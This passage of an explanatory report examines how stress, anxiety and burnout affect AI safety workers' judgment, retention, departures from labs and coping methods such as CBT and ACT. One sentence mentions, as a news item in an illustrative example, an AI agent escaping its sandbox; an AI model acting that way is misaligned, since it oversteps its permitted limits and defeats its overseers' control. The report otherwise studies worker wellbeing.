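All of these gaps are small, because the figures in the last column are close to the 50% expected if stress, anxiety or burnout made no difference. A manager could not spot such a gap by watching a single employee.

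Of these abilities, cognitive flexibility is the most closely related to changing plans. In a typical test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, and those who stick to the old rule score badly. A researcher who continues a project after a result that should have ended it makes a similar mistake. But dropping a project is harder than switching rules in a card game, which takes seconds, because it may disappoint a funder and colleagues.

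Shields and colleagues found that brief stress made people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping themselves from making a habitual movement. It had hardly any effect on easy memory tasks (effect size 0.05) and a larger one on hard tasks (0.30). If this carries over to real life, a stressed worker could answer email as well as ever but struggle to compare four job offers in her head.

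In *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems and told some of them to expect electric shocks. Those students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically.

### Does stress make people reckless or cautious?

Starcke and Brand found that stressed people chased rewards and took risks slightly more. This hurt them in tasks where risk-taking loses money (effect size 0.26) and made no difference in other tasks (0.01). Individual studies disagree. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* describes some in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, some that found the opposite or no difference between the sexes, and some in which everyone became more careful. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* reports no effect, and *No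 Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Intertemporal Choice* reports that stress did not make people more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later.

*Stress and risk preferences versus noise* suggests that careless mistakes might explain some of the disagreement. Suppose a woman picks the safe option in eight of ten gambles when calm. If stress leaves her attitude to risk unchanged but makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, she will pick the safe option 7.4 times on average and appear bolder. In a different set of ten gambles, where she would pick the safe option only twice when calm, the same lapses would raise the average to 2.6 and make her appear more cautious.

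### How worry takes up working memory

Worry is mostly silent speech. *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention* (Spalding and Nicholls, 2021) reports that researchers usually assume worry occupies the part of working memory that holds words and sounds. Worry also takes up attention, which people need to keep track of a task and switch between its parts.

A policy analyst comparing two jobs has to remember the salary, the length of the contract and what her partner said about moving, while working out which job would be more useful. If she is also thinking "we have three years left", she can keep less of this in mind. She may forget the length of the contract and decide without considering it.

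Eysenck and colleagues (2007) distinguish how well an anxious person performs from how much effort it takes. An anxious analyst may still reach a sound conclusion by going over the facts a third time, so a test that measured only her answer would not show the extra effort.

Moran's meta-analysis fits this account, but most of the studies measured only a correlation. *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* notes that poor cognitive performance can also make people anxious. The account also applies most to decisions people make in their heads. Someone who spends a month on a career choice can write down the options, sleep on them and show the list to a friend, none of which depends much on how many things she can remember at once.

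### Burnout among people who are still working

In *Cognitive function in clinical burnout*, patients with burnout did worse on tests of attention, memory and executive function, and the gap in working memory was largest on the most demanding tasks (0.47). Their general knowledge and visual-spatial ability were about normal. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a large deficit (0.95) to a modest advantage (0.27).

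The evidence that burnout impairs thinking is much weaker for people who feel burned out but still go to work than for patients who need professional treatment. *Cognitive performance in both clinical and non-clinical burnout* (2014) compared 33 patients, 29 burned-out people without a diagnosis and 30 healthy people. Both burned-out groups reported trouble thinking, but only the patients did worse on the tests, mainly by reacting more slowly. Most AI safety workers who report burnout in surveys are probably not like the patients.

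Koutsimani and Montgomery (2022), in *Cognitive functioning in non-clinical burnout*, tested Greek employees three times over 17 months. Exhaustion didn't predict performance on any task. More cynical employees were slightly worse at copying a complex drawing but slightly better at a simple reading task. With so many tests, these results could easily be due to chance. The sample also shrank from 104 people to 55. By contrast, *Cognitive functioning, sleep quality, and work performance in non-clinical burnout* found that burned-out workers did worse than healthy ones on two of six tests, and that the gap grew as the tests became more complex.

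People are also poor judges of their own impairment. *Objective cognitive functioning in patients with stress-related disorders* cites studies in which self-reported cognitive problems had little or no relationship with test results, and suggests that perfectionism or a negative self-image may lead patients to overstate their problems. This is a reason for caution about Greenberg's survey, in which 52% of respondents said their problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. But tests can also miss real harm. Patients in the three-group study found the tests more tiring and demanding than healthy people did, and someone who can concentrate for an hour with great effort may not be able to keep it up for a week.

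### Weeks and months of stress

Nearly all the experiments behind the figures on brief stress tested people within an hour or two of a stressful task, such as doing a mock job interview or holding a hand in ice water. Shields and colleagues explain that deliberately putting volunteers under chronic stress is extremely difficult and possibly unethical. AI safety workers, however, may worry about the same danger for years.

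Some researchers think stress shifts people from goal-directed to habitual choice, so that they repeat what used to work instead of acting to get what they want now. In 2009, Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf taught people to choose symbols that delivered chocolate milk or orange juice, then had them eat chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Unstressed people then chose the symbol for the flavour they had just eaten less often, while those who had put a hand in ice water beforehand kept choosing it.

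Later attempts have mostly failed to confirm this for brief stress. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated two of the original experiments with 80 and 95 people. Even their unstressed participants kept choosing the unwanted flavour, so there was no goal-directed behaviour for stress to disrupt. Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, trained 129 people to press particular keys for money and then changed the task. Stressed participants were no more likely than others to press the old keys. The result was the same after accounting for how much chronic stress people reported.

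Some evidence suggests that chronic stress makes decisions worse. Soares and colleagues (2012), in *Stress-Induced Changes in Human Decision-Making Are Reversible*, tested medical students after months of preparation for a decisive exam. These students were more likely than their less stressed peers to keep choosing rewards they no longer wanted, but the difference disappeared after six weeks of rest. *Psychosocial stress reversibly disrupts prefrontal processing and attentional control* (2009) likewise found that students were worse at shifting their attention after a month of exam stress and recovered after a month without it.

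These studies were small and did not randomly assign students to take the exam. Long hours and lost sleep could have caused the impairment even without worry. Students also know when the exam will end and can rest afterward. AI safety workers may have no comparable break, so the students' recovery doesn't show that these workers would recover as quickly or completely.

Lasting stress may make people more averse to risk, the opposite of brief stress's effect. Shen and He (2026), in *The Effects of Chronic Stress on Decision Making*, associate chronic stress with a tendency to avoid losses rather than pursue gains. *Stress Induces Contextual Blindness in Lotteries and Coordination Games* cites an experiment in which volunteers became more averse to risk over eight days of taking pills that raised their level of cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. The paper calls this chronic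 stress, but the pills are an imperfect substitute, because Shields and colleagues found striking differences between the effects of cortisol and those of real stress.

*Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol* notes that, outside the laboratory, chronically stressed people take out more high-interest loans and are less willing to give up income now for more later. But poverty causes stress and also leaves people with few other ways to pay the rent. A high-interest loan may be the best option for someone whose bank has turned her down.

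If chronic stress makes people cautious and reliant on habit, the typical mistake of a worn-out AI safety worker may be to stick with what she is already doing. She might keep running a project that stopped being useful a year ago because she can't face planning another.

### Threatened organisations

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981) that groups and organisations become rigid under threat. They take in less information, rely on what they already believe, and leave decisions to fewer people at the top, so they tend to repeat familiar actions. Staw and his co-authors thought this could help if the threat was also familiar. A fire crew, for example, does well to follow its drill without discussion, but doing so is dangerous when the problem is new and the drill doesn't fit it.

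Suppose a company releases a model far more capable than anyone expected. Over a weekend, the director of a twelve-person AI safety organisation and one trusted colleague cancel the year's plan and move everyone to emergency policy work. They don't ask the engineer who has already tested the model and knows that the most alarming result came from a faulty test.

Later tests support only part of the thesis. *Group Decision Making Under Threat* (Gladstein and Reilly, 1985) studied groups of management students running simulated companies. Groups under threat used less information, but control did not pass to fewer people. *Group Decision Making Under Stress* (Driskell and Salas, 1991) found that stressed navy trainees became more willing to accept information from a partner, whether the partner ranked above or below them.

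These groups were temporary, though, and nobody's career depended on the result. The experiments also can't show how much discussion is best. If a government asks for comments by Friday, having two people rather than twelve write them over a weekend may be the only way to meet the deadline.

### When a short deadline justifies a drastic choice

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg described constant alertness as a state that prepares people to take drastic action. AI safety workers have many drastic options, such as dropping out of a degree or spending their savings, and some of these would be sensible if time really were short.

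Suppose a PhD student has two years left and an offer to test AI models now. Count each year of her work as 1 unit without the degree and 1.5 units with it. If she has good reason to believe that only the next four years matter, leaving now gives 4 units, while finishing first gives two years at 1.5, or 3 units. She should leave, however afraid she is.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that only four years matter and a 70% chance that she has twenty. Leaving gives an average of 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.2 units, and finishing gives 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 27 = 19.8. One evening she reads about an AI agent escaping its sandbox, lies awake until 4 a.m. and drafts a letter to her supervisor. If her estimate is still 30%, finishing is still better. Even if the news has raised it to 50%, finishing is better by 15 units to 12. With these numbers, she would have to be more than 87.5% sure of the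 short deadline for leaving to be the better choice.

The result assumes that all years matter equally. If a year of work mattered five times as much when time was short, she would need to be only about 58% sure. She could reasonably argue for a factor like that, because there would be fewer chances to prevent the disaster. But she should choose the factor before she does the calculation, or she may pick whichever number justifies the letter.

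She may also have overlooked a third option, a leave of absence. Many universities allow one, and it would let her take the job and return if she turned out to be wrong. Keinan's students answered before they had seen all the options, which suggests that a frightened person tends to miss this sort of alternative. Waiting two weeks to find out whether her university allows a leave would use less than 1% of the time available, even with a four-year deadline.

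### Savings and children

A risk of catastrophe reduces the value of saving for old age in the same way as a lower return, though saving can seem pointless to someone who expects a catastrophe. Suppose a 40-year-old's savings grow by 4% a year after inflation, so that $100 becomes about $267 in 25 years. If there is a 20% chance that she won't live to use the money, its average value to her is $213, the same as if it grew by 3.1% a year with no risk of catastrophe. Even a 50% chance only lowers the equivalent rate to about 1.2%. People do save less when returns are poor, and it would be reasonable for her to work fewer hours or take a better holiday. It would be much harder to justify spending everything, because she would be poor if she survived. AI could also make everyone rich or make money worthless, which would weaken the case for saving, but if she counted on either, she would be relying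 on another uncertain forecast.

Decisions about having children are harder to calculate. Rodriguez said that some people wonder whether to delay having them, or not have them at all, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. Expecting little time doesn't clearly favour waiting, since a couple may want a child sooner to have those years together. If a woman of 37 waits five years and the catastrophe she feared doesn't happen, she may no longer be able to have a child. She may decide to wait anyway, or decide that she never wanted children, and neither choice shows that stress has impaired her judgment, though it would be more worrying if her answer changed with each week's news.

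### Frontier labs and long shots

An engineer might join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models, because she thinks safety work there will reach the systems that matter, because doing something enormous relieves her dread, or both. The dread doesn't make the job a bad idea. To decide well, she would compare it with the best job she could get elsewhere, talk to people who have left the lab, and write down what would make her resign. The last step is important because she may find it hard to change course once she is tired and has friends and shares in the company.

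Hopelessness can also push people towards long shots. An ice hockey team that is one goal down with a minute left will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. With its net empty, the team is more likely to concede a goal than to score one, but losing by two is no worse than losing by one. Some AI safety workers similarly reason that if ordinary research and regulation are bound to fail, even a wild plan is worth trying.

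That argument works only if the ordinary plans really are almost hopeless and the wild plan can't make things worse. Suppose steady policy work would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a dramatic campaign has a 1% chance of lowering it by 5 points. On average, the campaign would lower the risk by 0.05 points, half as much as the policy work. Someone in despair may round the 0.1 down to zero, which makes the campaign look like the only option left. They may also forget that it could backfire. If the campaign also had a 10% chance of discrediting the cause and raising the risk by 1 point, it would do more harm than good on average. Long shots can still be right for the field as a whole, if a few people try them while most do something else.

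### How much work does distress cost?

In August 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, to estimate how much productivity the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6–7% of the workforce's total output, with an 80% interval of about 3–13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's reasoning but found the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the true loss was larger.

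A 6.5% loss across about 1,100 full-time workers at dedicated organisations would be like losing 72 of them. The writer thought the field should be willing to pay at least millions of dollars to reduce the loss by one percentage point. If each worker costs $150,000 a year, one point is worth about $1.65 million a year, so the guess is plausible if the improvement lasts.

Any such estimate multiplies the share of people who lose output by how much each loses. If Greenberg's survey figure of 52% held for the whole field, an overall loss of 6.5% would mean that each affected person lost 12.5% of their output, or about five hours of a 40-hour week. But if people with problems were twice as likely to answer the survey, the true share would be about 35%, and the same individual loss would give an overall loss of 4.4%. The writer also assumed that AI safety workers resemble the survey's other respondents,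 which nobody has checked. The calculation also treats distress as the cause of lost work, although a project that is going badly can cause distress too.

One commenter objected that the strain and much of the effort come from the same belief, that AI could cause a catastrophe and too few people are working to prevent it. This belief makes people anxious, but it also leads them to change careers and work hard. Suppose a researcher works 50 hours a week because of it and loses five of them to anxiety. If she stopped believing it, she might be calm and work 40 hours, which is five fewer useful hours than before. If she kept the belief and lost the anxiety, she would gain five. The estimate of lost output assumes that people can lose the anxiety without losing the belief.

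In Saalwirth's studies of climate distress, worry was associated with action and hopelessness with lower wellbeing, so people might be able to shed some of the hopelessness without losing their motivation. The commenter agreed that the problem was worth tackling, and not only because of lost productivity.

A percentage of lost output also doesn't measure whether people are working on the right things. A team that works hard for a year on a project it should have dropped after three months loses nine months, but its timesheets make it look highly productive.

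## Does distress drive people out of AI safety work?

The field loses more work when a researcher leaves than when she loses five hours a week to anxiety. Nobody seems to have published how many AI safety workers leave each year, let alone how many leave because of distress. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of former trainees, turnover at AI companies, research on another occupation and a few public resignations.

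### How many trainees stay?

The training programme MATS has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021 and reports that 80% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier call for applications, MATS gave the same figure for alumni who had graduated before 2025. The earlier statement is more informative because it excludes recent graduates. Most participants go on to a funded extension, so recent graduates could count as working in the field while MATS was still supporting them.

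The 80% figure describes a single point in time, so it includes people who left the field for a year and came back. The other 20% includes people who never found a job in the field as well as people who had one and quit. The figure therefore can't be converted into a yearly rate of leaving. Even if everyone had found a job, the rate would be about 11% if the typical alumnus had graduated two years earlier, and 20% if the typical alumnus had graduated only one year earlier.

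In a 2024 survey by MATS, 49% of the 72 alumni who answered were working or interning in alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The combined 78% counts an independent researcher as having stayed whether she has a two-year grant or is living on savings while she applies for one.

Only 46% of the alumni from those programmes answered. The true share still in the field could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to about 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well inside that range, but people who have left the field have less reason to respond. MATS warns that its 2025 survey, with 123 responses, is skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

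Measured retention depends as much on how staying in the field is defined as on the response rate. MATS followed up with 18 participants five months after a 2024 extension. Eleven worked full-time on AI safety, four did some work related to it, and the other three were the unemployed alumni mentioned earlier. Retention was 83% if the four count as having stayed, and 61% otherwise.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay found a similar figure for a wider group, with about 80% of the 647 fellows mentioned earlier working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye who counted, and calls the result preliminary. He could include only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may not mention it. He has not yet measured how many were still in the field after one, two or three years.

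Clay also estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Whether they have left AI safety is a matter of opinion. A researcher who trains new models at Anthropic may believe she is still reducing the risk, while a campaigner may think she is adding to it.

None of these surveys measured distress, but the 2024 extension participants described doubts about their careers. At least 60% of the 16 who responded worried about competition for scarce jobs, and 30–50% mentioned funding and stability. Fewer mentioned work–life balance or wondered whether alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) was unsolvable. The questions were about career plans, so career worries are unsurprising. Still, some people may leave in distress that has little to do with extinction. One alumnus in the larger 2024 survey had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found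 short-term grants too stressful.

### Turnover at AI companies

Public data on AI companies mostly cover all their staff or all their researchers, and safety teams are a small part of either. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, estimated that 80% of employees who joined Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Many of Anthropic's senior staff say openly that AI could cause human extinction, so the company would be unlikely to rank first for retention if fear of AI reliably drove people out. But its staff also had fast-growing shares to wait for, and people may have joined already holding that belief and having learned to live with it. The comparison still suggests that other things can outweigh fear.

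The ratio of hires to departures, another common statistic, is easy to misread because it depends heavily on growth. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for every one who left and OpenAI hired 5.7, while DeepMind's ratio was down to about two by the third quarter of 2026. A lab with 1,000 researchers that loses 100 and hires 2,200 has a ratio of 22, while a lab of the same size that loses 50 and hires 50 has a ratio of 1, even though it kept more of its staff.

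Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan mostly ordinary reasons for the departures. Rivals offered more money or shares that might soon be worth a lot, morale had sunk, and people were frustrated by Google's position in the AI race. Some who had joined to do open-ended research ended up building products. A safety researcher could leave for any of these reasons, and a count of departures would not distinguish her from a colleague who left because of distress.

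Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. This is one former employee's count, but even if it is only roughly right, that rate would be far above the company's normal turnover.

Leaving OpenAI did not always mean leaving the field. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that John Schulman, who led OpenAI's alignment work, left in August 2024 for Anthropic, which earlier OpenAI safety staff had founded. In February 2025 he moved again, to the start-up Thinking Machines. OpenAI's and Anthropic's records would show his arrivals and departures, but not whether he was still working on safety.

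### From considering leaving to leaving

Greenberg found that 45% of respondents had considered cutting back or leaving, but this doesn't predict how many will leave. Someone who thought about quitting on one bad evening three years ago could say yes. To leave, a person usually has to look for another job, get an offer and accept it. Many stop along the way, perhaps because nobody else will sponsor their visa or because their manager fixes the problem.

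People who say they intend to leave are more likely to do so than those who don't, according to work by Peter Hom and colleagues (2017) cited in *Cyber Exodus* (Mehjabin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Even so, most people who say they intend to leave may stay.

In a hypothetical organisation of 100 workers, 45 have considered leaving. Over the next year, nine of those 45 leave, along with three of the other 55. Those who had considered leaving are almost four times as likely to go (20% against about 5%), but four-fifths of them stay. The organisation loses 12% of its staff, far less than the 45% who had considered leaving. The correlation between considering leaving and actually leaving is only about 0.22.

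A quarter of the people who left in this example had not considered leaving at the time of the survey. In real organisations, such people might leave because they lose their funding, fall ill, get an unexpected offer or have their team closed. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reports that OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team, whose purpose was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, in February 2026.

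People on short contracts can leave without ever deciding to. A permanent employee who is too exhausted to decide anything will usually stay, because resigning takes effort, but an equally exhausted researcher on a six-month grant may leave by failing to write the next application. The field could therefore lose more people on short contracts than permanent employees under the same strain, even if both groups thought about leaving equally often.

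### What cybersecurity workers write before they quit

Cybersecurity is a useful comparison because it also involves technical work against constant threats. Mehjabin and colleagues collected 354,861 posts written between 2018 and April 2026 in five Reddit communities. After a simpler program had picked out posts about distress at work, a language model labelled each one for four symptoms of burnout and, separately, for any intention to leave a job or the profession.

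Of the posts with none of the four symptoms, 2.7% mentioned leaving or thinking about it. Among posts with all four, 51.3% did. The researchers then compared posts that had exactly one symptom:

| Symptom in the post | Share that mentioned leaving |
|---|---|
| Mental distance (indifference, cynicism or working on autopilot) | 40.7% |
| Exhaustion | 20.8% |
| Emotional impairment (intense or persistent reactions to work) | 11.7% |
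| Cognitive impairment (trouble with memory, attention or decisions) | 7.9% |

People who had stopped caring were about twice as likely to mention leaving as people who were only exhausted. They also more often described a clash of values with the work or employer, which came up in 46% of their posts, compared with 15% of the other posts with burnout symptoms. Exhausted people often wrote about a lack of staff or resources, but people who had stopped caring were no more likely than others to mention this.

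This result may be partly circular, because someone who writes that none of the work matters is already close to saying she wants to leave. Mental distance was also harder to identify than exhaustion. Two trained coders agreed about mental distance on only 76 of 100 posts, compared with 91 for exhaustion. The percentages describe posts, not people, and nobody checked whether the writers quit. People who are happy at work may also have little reason to write about it on Reddit.

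If the pattern held in AI safety, the most common complaints would not be the best predictors of who leaves. Trouble switching off, the top complaint in Greenberg's survey, is almost the opposite of mental distance. The second, imposter syndrome, resembles the doubts about one's own ability that appeared in 78% of the posts with cognitive impairment, the symptom that least often went with leaving. A manager worried about a tester who answers messages at midnight might overlook a colleague who no longer believes in the tests.

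The manager might not hear about either of them. In a survey that Mehjabin and colleagues cite, 60% of cybersecurity workers said they were unlikely to tell management about stress or burnout.

Mehjabin and colleagues also examined whether posts about burnout increased in the weeks after many severe software vulnerabilities were discovered. They ran many tests, found a link in one, and attributed it to chance. So a run of alarming AI incidents might not immediately drive people out of AI safety work either, though comparing one week with another would miss strain that builds up over months.

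### Why three researchers resigned

People leave jobs because they are exhausted, frightened, morally opposed to something their employer does, or offered something better. Asking what would have kept them helps to separate these reasons. An exhausted tester might stay if given a month's rest. Someone who panics whenever she reads about AI might need treatment or a job that exposes her to it less. None of these would satisfy a person who thinks the company is doing wrong, because she wants the company to change.

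Zoë Hitzig's reasons are the clearest of the three. She resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 after two years as a researcher and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. CNN reports that she had "deep reservations" about OpenAI's plans for advertising. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she warned that the company could use what they had shared to manipulate them. OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN. She objected to a business decision on moral grounds, and her objection did not depend on any view about extinction.

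Mrinank Sharma's reasons are harder to classify. Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left the same week with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but did not say exactly why he was leaving. Axios reports that he left partly to write poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. Fear, disappointment and wanting a different life could all have contributed.

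Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to get ahead of its rivals, but thought the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. He left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

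Giving up the shares makes it less likely that he left for ordinary career reasons. His statements express both fear and a moral objection. Neither company immediately responded to Huamani. An Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*.

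Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He was not an AI safety worker in the usual sense, so the field did not lose a safety researcher when he resigned, and he may have become a campaigner for it.

None of the reported statements mentions exhaustion, but it may still have played a part. Resignation letters are usually meant to persuade, and a writer who wants people to worry about AI has good reason to leave out her own exhaustion. People who leave because of panic attacks or burnout rarely say so publicly, so well-known resignations will make leaving on principle look more common than it is.

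Many people with the same fears stay. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also quotes his colleague Samuel Marks, who said concern generally increases with seniority. If Marks is right, fear evidently doesn't drive out the most worried people before they reach senior jobs. Senior staff may know more, though, or feel they have more power to change things.

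Workers can also object without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). A worker who believes she can influence her employer has a reason to stay regardless of how frightened she is.

### How departures could change the field's average p(doom)

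If distress does push people out, it could change what the field appears to believe. Suppose half of 100 workers have a p(doom) of 10% and half have 50%, so the average is 30%. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second leave over a few years, 45 people at 10% and 35 at 50% remain, and the average falls to 27.5% even though nobody changed their mind.

The median, which surveys often report instead, would fall much further, from 30% to 10%, because most of the remaining workers say 10%. Real answers are more spread out than in this example, so the drop would usually be smaller. But if worried experts left, a newspaper could easily misreport the drop as experts becoming less worried.

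New recruits can hide this. If 20 people replace those who left, and 15 of them say 50% and five say 10%, the average returns to 30%. Surveys taken before and after would show the same average, though a fifth of the field had turned over. If more than 15 of the recruits were pessimists, the average would rise above 30% without anyone changing their mind.

Pessimists may not be the ones who leave. Someone who comes to believe the risk is only 1% has a good reason to work on malaria instead, and may leave without any distress. If enough people did this, the average p(doom) among those who stayed would rise. Pessimists who think their work could help have the strongest reason to stay, while those who have lost hope may see no point, so two people who both put the risk at 50% could make opposite choices.

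Selective exit would also distort comparisons between long-serving and new staff. If veterans report less distress than newcomers, they may have learned to cope, or their most distressed colleagues may have left.

### What the field would have to record

Measuring how many people leave AI safety would require following everyone who starts a fellowship, grant or job in the field, including those who later stop answering emails. Every six months, someone would need to record whether each person still works on AI safety, for how many hours, for whom, and when their funding ends. Changing employers should not count as leaving the field, and neither should sick leave like that reported at the UK AI Security Institute. Moves from safety research to building more capable models should have their own category, so that readers can decide whether to count them as departures.

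A study of departures should record workers' distress and p(doom) before they leave, because people who have just resigned may remember themselves as more unhappy than they were, or turn an ordinary disagreement with a manager into a matter of principle. In an exit interview, the interviewer could ask for all the person's reasons for leaving and what would have changed their mind. The interviewer should not be the former employer, because the person may still need a reference.

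Even distress that comes before a departure may not have caused it. If a fellow's grant ends in August, the loss of funding may make her anxious in May and force her to leave by September. It would help to compare her with equally anxious people who had two years left on their contracts. If most of them stayed, she probably left because her funding ended.

This study would be easier to run than most of the other studies the field lacks. If 10% of calm workers and 20% of distressed ones left within a year, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The training fellowships alone expected at least 2,000 graduates in 2026. The programmes already know who started and when, so they would mainly need to agree on what counts as leaving and keep following up with participants.

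## Which ways of coping have evidence behind them?

Many therapists would offer a distressed worker cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. A common CBT exercise is to weigh the evidence for and against a fear. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Greenberg gave the example of someone who notices herself thinking that a friend may no longer like her because the friend hasn't texted back. She often feels better after weighing the evidence.

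Greenberg thinks that questioning whether a fear is realistic doesn't help people who fear an existential catastrophe, because most of them have already studied the evidence and still believe the danger is real. A therapist could spend three sessions asking a client whether AI might really kill everyone without making the client any less afraid.

Weighing the evidence can still help with beliefs that surround the main fear. Greenberg said that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. A client who puts p(doom) at 40% but keeps telling herself "we're all going to die" could benefit from noticing that this overstates her own estimate. She could also examine the belief that taking Sunday off would make her partly to blame for extinction.

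### What therapy can change

Two researchers may both put the risk at 30%, while one thinks about it for ten minutes in the evening and the other for three hours in bed. Therapy can aim to reduce the time the second researcher spends thinking about the risk without disputing the estimate.

Cutting back on compulsive news checking is a good first step. Greenberg estimated that at least 97% of the time, people who check the news are only reminded of a danger they already knew about. He subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day. People who work on AI need more news than that, so he suggests that they choose a few sources they trust and ignore the rest. They can then rely on those sources for important events instead of checking all day.

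CBT clients often test a belief by changing what they do. A safety tester who checks X forty times a day may believe she would otherwise miss something vital. For a month, she could get her news only from two newsletters, read at nine each morning, then count how many of the stories she missed would have changed her work.

Other people avoid the subject. Therapists usually treat avoidance by helping clients approach what they fear in small steps. Someone afraid of dogs learns this way that most dogs are harmless. A researcher who has stopped opening incident reports can't learn that AI is harmless, but she can learn that she can read one, feel awful for twenty minutes and then carry on with her day.

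Greenberg would ask someone who feels guilty about resting what moral standard she has broken, and whether everyone in her position has a duty to work 80 hours a week. He points out that even an Olympic athlete who cares only about winning takes days off. He also warns against replacing an hour of scrolling with an hour of something productive, because the person still needs rest. A walk or a call with a friend would meet that need better.

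Guilt is hard to give up partly because it motivates people to work. Greenberg calls motivating oneself through harsh self-criticism "dirty fuel", a term he takes from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. It often works for a while but does a lot of psychological harm. Greenberg suggests trying other motives, such as curiosity or the company of a collaborator, on small, low-stakes tasks.

For hopelessness, he recommends behavioural activation, a treatment for depression. The client picks something she used to enjoy, predicts how much she will enjoy it now, does it, and then rates how much she enjoyed it. Depressed people usually enjoy the activity more than they predicted. The client can do this without deciding whether humanity has a future.

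These techniques could plausibly help even if the therapist and client disagree about AI. But nobody seems to have tested them on AI safety workers, so the evidence for them comes from other people with other fears.

### Problems, feelings and meaning

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman distinguished problem-focused coping, which means trying to change the situation, from emotion-focused coping, which means trying to change how one feels about it. Folkman later added meaning-focused coping, in which people draw on their values and beliefs to keep going while the problem remains.

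Suppose a policy researcher learns that a bill she worked on for a year has failed. If she starts drafting a better one, her coping is problem-focused. If she goes for a run and complains to a friend, it is emotion-focused. If she reminds herself that most safety laws took several attempts and that she would rather spend her life on this work than on anything else, it is meaning-focused.

Problem-focused coping suits problems that people can solve, and emotion-focused coping suits those they can't do anything about. The risk from AI doesn't fit neatly into either group because one worker can affect it slightly but can't control it. If she relies on problem-focused coping alone, she will always have more left to do.

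In a 2012 questionnaire study, the Swedish psychologist Maria Ojala examined how 12-year-olds coped with climate change. Children who used more problem-focused coping did more for the environment but also felt worse in general. Those who used more meaning-focused coping also did more for the environment, and they had higher wellbeing. Among the children who relied most on problem-focused coping, those who also used meaning-focused coping felt less bad. The children answered only one questionnaire, so the link may run the other way, with happier children finding it easier to see meaning.

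In *Higher levels of eco-distress in psychotherapy out-patients with depressive and anxious symptoms* (2025), Gebhardt, Beckord and colleagues asked 203 therapy patients in Heidelberg about nine ways of coping with their feelings about climate change, and measured their environmental distress with three questionnaires. Patients who ruminated more, or catastrophised more (dwelt on how terrible something is), had higher distress on all three. More surprisingly, those who planned what to do had higher distress on one questionnaire, and those who looked for something to learn from the situation had higher distress on another. Patients who told themselves that there are worse things in life had lower distress on two of the three, but that thought is unlikely to comfort someone who expects human extinction.

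The finding on catastrophising is partly circular, because one of the items measuring it was "I keep thinking about how horrible climate change is", which a distressed person would agree with almost by definition. The study supports rumination and catastrophising as targets for therapy, but it can't show that people would feel better if they stopped.

Gebhardt and colleagues also questioned fewer than 80 of the patients again five months later. Changes in their depression or general anxiety did not reliably predict changes in their environmental distress. If this holds in larger samples, a worker who gets treatment for depression may recover her energy and appetite but remain just as afraid of AI.

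### Accepting a danger while fighting it

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) seems well suited to a fear that may be realistic, because it doesn't depend on showing that the fear is false. In *Acceptance and commitment therapy as an approach for working with climate distress*, Williams and Samuel describe ACT's aim as psychological flexibility, which means being open to and aware of one's experience while staying engaged with life.

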